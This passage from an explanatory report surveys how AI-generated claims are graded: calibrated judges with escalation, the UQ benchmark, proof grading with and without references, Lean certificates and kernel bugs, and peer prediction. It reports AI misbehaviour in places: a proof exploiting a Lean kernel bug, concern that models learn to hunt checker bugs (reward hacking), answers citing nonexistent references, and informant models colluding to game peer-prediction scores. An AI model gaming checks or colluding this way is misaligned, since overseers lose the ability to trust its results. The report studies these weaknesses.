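DeepFact refers a case when a challenger disagrees with the key, but a grader can also refer a case when its own judge has low confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to calculate how confident a judge must be for its verdicts to match human ones at a chosen rate.

The judge compares two responses and reports its confidence in its choice. The developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects about 500 cases with human verdicts. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for sampling error. It keeps the lowest threshold reached before that limit exceeds the allowed 10%.

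Suppose 200 cases are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 27 of 300 cases. The observed rate is 9%, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so this threshold fails.

In 1,000 trials on a set of summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and a 90% target, a version that used only the observed rate, with no allowance for luck, met the target in 47.5% of trials. The full method met it in 90.8%, in line with its guarantee of meeting the target at least 90% of the time.

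Judges are overconfident, so their raw confidence figures are unreliable. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge examples of choices by several annotators, ask it to predict each annotator's choice on the new case, and average the predictions. This halved GPT-4's calibration error.

Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and if the strongest judge is also unsure, the grader abstains. In the summary test, the chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases, and the two cheaper models decided more than half of those. In a test on chatbot answers, people also agreed less with each other on the kind of case that the judges skipped (82%) than on the rest (90%).

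The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It still held when the new responses came from different models, but Jung and colleagues did not test it on a model trained to score well with the judge. The guarantee is also an average over all judged cases, so agreement could be much lower on a particular subject.

Escalating a case to a stronger judge helps little if that judge makes the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, and escalation brought only small gains.

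### Agreement with people is not truth

In *Trust or Escalate*, a verdict counts as correct if it matches the preference of most annotators. In one published example, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" was. The first response is "A great electrical engineer". The second is longer, refers to Tesla as "she", and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. The judge and every annotator preferred the second response, so the verdict counts as correct.

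The same applies if people label claims as true or false. Valjakka and colleagues warn that agreement among raters doesn't show that their labels measure factual correctness. Suppose a developer had set the threshold using the DeepFact experts' first labels, which were right on 60.8% of the hidden tests. A judge that agreed with those labels 90% of the time would be right on between 51% and 71% of the same claims. If the judge agreed equally often with the audited labels, which were right on 90.9%, it would be right on at least 81%.

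## Claims that no published source covers

A stronger judge or a better-read auditor can settle a claim only if evidence for or against it exists somewhere. When a model answers a question that nobody has answered before, the grader has no source to retrieve and no answer key to check against. In mathematics, the model can supply a proof that a program can check. In most other subjects it can't, so the grader has to rely on a judge's opinion or compare what several informants say.

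### Unsolved questions as a benchmark

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a benchmark from questions with no known answer. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites of Stack Exchange, a network where volunteers answer each other's questions, and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Simple rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had attracted many views and votes, and had no answers at all. This left 33,916.
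2. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed the question and the attempt. A question survived if it was clear, solvable in principle and objective, if the attempt seemed at most 40% likely to be right, and if experts seemed at most 70% likely to solve it. This left 7,685.
3. People chose the final 500.

Most of the questions (395) are about science or mathematics. One asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have answers that nobody posted to Stack Exchange.

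A judge screens each candidate answer with three tests. It first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. Finally, it decides whether the answer is correct and complete. The judge runs each test three times and rejects the answer after a single failure.

Nie and colleagues tested how well this works by having several judges assess answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, without seeing the known correct answers. Only about 13% of the answers they assessed were correct. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the published results.

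| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, three tests | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three tests, both must accept | 25% | 6% | 40% |

With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted almost every answer, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was right. The stricter judges rejected most of the wrong answers but also most of the right ones, and even the strictest accepted more wrong answers than right ones. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time, more often than any judge in the table.

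The judges also disagreed erratically about which models gave the best answers, so a leaderboard based on their verdicts would be unreliable. Nie and colleagues use the judges only to rule answers out. A model gets credit for a question when people have confirmed its answer, so UQ is a form of referral in which the judges first reduce the number of answers people have to check.

In the first round, answers to 144 of the 500 questions passed the judges. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the failed answers cited nonexistent references that the judges had missed. A search would have caught many of these references, because published sources can usually settle whether a paper exists even when they can't settle the question it supposedly answers.

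In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still listed ten solved questions and nine models, all released in 2025. GPT-5 had passed the judges on 88 questions, more than any other model listed, but had no confirmed answers. People had checked only some of those 88 answers, so the others could still be correct. The count of solved questions depends on how much reviewing volunteers do, so it is a poor guide to what current models can solve.

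### What a judge loses without a reference

UQ's judges have no reference solution because none exists. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse grading is without one, using problems that do have solutions. Three models each wrote proofs for 145 math competition problems, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Language models then scored the same proofs, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists which steps earn points.

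The best judge, o3, was off by 0.96 points on average when it had both documents and by 1.68 when it had neither. It gave a proof a higher score without them in over 60% of cases. On proofs that experts had scored 0 to 2, o3 was too generous by an average of 1.7 points without the documents. But on proofs scored 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with the documents than without them.

Without a reference, the gap between the scores of good and bad proofs shrinks by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. That is bad for training, which relies on differences between scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a reference can't tell how much progress a proof has made toward a solution.

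Some weaker judges lost more accuracy without the reference solution and marking scheme. DeepSeek-R1 scored proofs 0.7 points too high on average with both documents and 2.6 points too high with neither, and without them its ranking of the proofs had almost no relation to the experts' ranking. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. The average error for o3 was 1.07 with only the scheme and 1.33 with only the solution.

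Part of this advantage may come from knowing the experts' criteria rather than the mathematics, because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, it agreed less well with the experts. Impressive-looking work can also mislead a judge that has a reference. The best grader in the study, which combined five runs of o3 that each had both documents, sometimes gave credit to proofs that used sophisticated methods even though their central claims were false.

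The study covers only competition problems, which have fairly short solutions. Research-level proofs would probably be harder to judge, and the judge would usually have no marking scheme.

### Proofs that a program can check

Some claims include everything a grader needs to check them. If a model says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the numbers to check. The failing inputs in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment are another example.

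A mathematical proof can work the same way if it is detailed enough. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step in a formal proof follows from the foundations of mathematics by the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps for people to check comfortably, so they rely on programs called proof assistants. Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, has a small program at its core, the *kernel*, that must accept every proof.

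Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI at Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, though it was 13 million lines long.

A proof checker's kernel rejects any formal proof that lacks a necessary step, so a proof can't mislead by omission the way a quotation chosen by a model can. The grader doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

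When Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. It stays unsettled until someone proves it or its negation. Rewarding a model only for accepted proofs would therefore penalize true conjectures it can't prove, but it would also give the model no reward for making up theorems.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, so a person has to read it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

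A mistake that made the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem false would come to light because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a slip required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the condition, so the statement would be automatically true and Lean would accept a short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

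An expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those definitions.

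Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45% of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. A grader that gave full marks to any paper whose code ran without errors would have credited roughly one main result in eight without checking it.

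The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't match the written one. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it means that a grader can't use the Lean certificate to score the written explanation.

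### Errors in the checker

A bug in the kernel could make Lean accept a false theorem. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a kernel bug and also passed an outdated version of a separate checker, which had an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they learned of the kernel bug.

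Such bugs matter for training because a model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to look for them, a form of reward hacking. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical, having never seen an AI agent try it without being told to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, including one with a formal proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used that kernel in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

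Some mathematicians think a certificate isn't enough. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman would claim to know a theorem only after studying the proof. That is a reasonable standard for understanding mathematics, but a grader only needs to know whether the claim is true. The authority is also a program that anyone can rerun, not the model that made the claim.

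### Two theorems from autumn 2026

The *exponential time hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis, from 1999, says that there is a number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps for formulas with *n* variables. In late October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method, along with a Lean proof. It needs roughly

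2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, leaving out constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than *cn* for any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false.

Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead, though he had not verified the proof himself. By then, Anthropic had released its own paper and two researchers had posted simpler proofs, so the Lean certificate was not the only evidence.

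The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker speed than the one in the paper. The weaker figure still refutes the hypothesis, so the main claim is unaffected. But a grader scoring the paper's exact formula would have to find support for it elsewhere.

A grader that relied on published sources might have marked "the hypothesis is false" as contradicted. Researchers had used the hypothesis as an assumption for years, so a literature search in September would have turned up many papers that took it for granted. The refutation also unsettled claims derived from the hypothesis, such as the claim that no method could find groups of *k* mutually connected points in a network much faster than trying every group. As Fortnow notes, such claims could still be true, but the argument that supported them no longer holds.

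The other theorem is about quantum computers. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that certain polynomials always have an influential variable. The conjecture covers polynomials of degree *d* whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If *v* measures how much the value varies, some bit should have an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, no matter how many bits there are.

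PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5. Flipping *x*₁ changes it by 0.2, but only if *x*₂ is 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change, which is 0.25 for *x*₄ and 0.02 for *x*₁. Anyone confirming the formal statement has to check that the Lean code defines influence this way.

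The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system. The system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson had written about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

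In both cases, people could accept a result that went beyond the literature without taking the model's word for it, which is possible even before anyone understands the proof. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

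A certificate doesn't cover what people say about the theorem. The Aaronson–Ambainis result implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs, if speed means how many times the computer has to read the input. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos posted that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which researchers already doubted existed, and doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithms. A model could exaggerate what a valid proof shows in the same way, and a grader would have to check that claim separately.

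### Why history and medicine are different

The claim that Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 can't be proved from axioms. Someone had to look at a clock and write the time down, and if that record is lost, even a perfect reasoner can't recover the time.

Lean could still check the reasoning in an argument about the past, but not the premises. Suppose a model dates the collapse of a village bridge to 1342 on the grounds that a flood destroyed it and the only flood that century was in 1342. Lean can confirm that the date follows from the two premises, but the grader would still need evidence of the flood.

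Medical claims have the same problem. If a model proposes that an old drug slows a rare disease, someone has to give the drug to patients and compare them with others who didn't take it to test this. The model could supply a table of results and the analysis code, and a grader could rerun the code but couldn't tell from the table whether the patients existed. A trial may settle the claim years later, which is too late for a training process that needs a reward within minutes.

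UQ's results are weak evidence for this pattern. None of its ten confirmed answers came from the 51 questions about culture, recreation, life and the arts, but an even spread across all 500 questions would have put only about one there.

### Peer prediction

When nobody can check a claim, a grader can still ask several informants and compare their answers. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to score those answers under the name *peer prediction*. It scores each answer by how much it helps to predict another informant's answer. Paying informants for agreeing would instead encourage everyone to give the most popular answer.

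Suppose no record explains why the village bridge collapsed, and the grader asks two old villagers whether the cause was a flood or a fire. Each remembers correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree 82% of the time. Before hearing from either, the grader gives a 50% chance that the second villager will say "flood". If the first says "flood", the grader raises that chance to 82%.

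The first villager's score is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability of the second villager's actual answer, divided by the old one. If the second also says "flood", the score is log₂(0.82/0.50), or 0.71. If the second says "fire", it is log₂(0.18/0.50), or −1.47. The average scores for different strategies are:

| What the first villager does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports the memory honestly | 0.32 |
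| Says "I don't know" | 0 |
| Guesses at random | −0.38 |
| Says the opposite of the memory | −1.08 |

Honesty has the highest average score, although the grader never learns what happened to the bridge. The rule also discourages guessing. In this example, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if the villager is more than about 72% sure.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the method to language models. Several models answer the same question. In each round, one of them is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, uses the source's answer to predict the target's. The source's reward is how much its answer raises the log probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer. A model's score is its average reward over the rounds in which it was the source.

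The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score because, unlike the judges in UQ or the judge of a debate, it doesn't have to decide who is right. A persuasive but false answer may convince the expert, but it will then make the expert's prediction of an honest target worse, and the source will lose points.

The method is meant to favor better-informed models. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong and so help the expert predict their answers, but someone who can't solve it is less able to help predict a correct solution.

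### Shared errors and coordination

The main weakness is that informants' errors may not be independent. Suppose both villagers grew up with a false legend that the bridge burned down. Both say "fire" and score 0.71 each. A third villager who saw the flood and says so would score −1.47 when paired with either of them.

The third villager could recover by explaining the error, for example, "It was a flood, but most people here believe the legend about a fire." The grader would then correctly predict that the others will say "fire". But the villager would earn points for knowing about the legend. Someone who had never heard of the flood could earn as many points by reporting only what most people believe.

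Hossain and colleagues found that language models often make the same errors. One likely reason is that the models learn from much of the same text. Two copies of one model might even invent the same time of birth for Ohtani. Each copy's answer would then help the expert predict the other's, so the method would reward the invented time as if it were knowledge.

Informants can also coordinate on purpose. If the two villagers secretly toss a coin and both report "flood" for heads and "fire" for tails, they always agree and score 0.71 every time, more than twice the average score for honest reports. The guarantees in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. Using models from different developers makes collusion harder, but it doesn't remove errors the models all learned from the same sources.

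Peer prediction is also little help when only one informant knows the answer. If a nurse remembers that Ohtani was born at 21:03 and nobody else has any idea, the nurse's answer doesn't help predict what the others will say, so it scores zero, the same as "I don't know".
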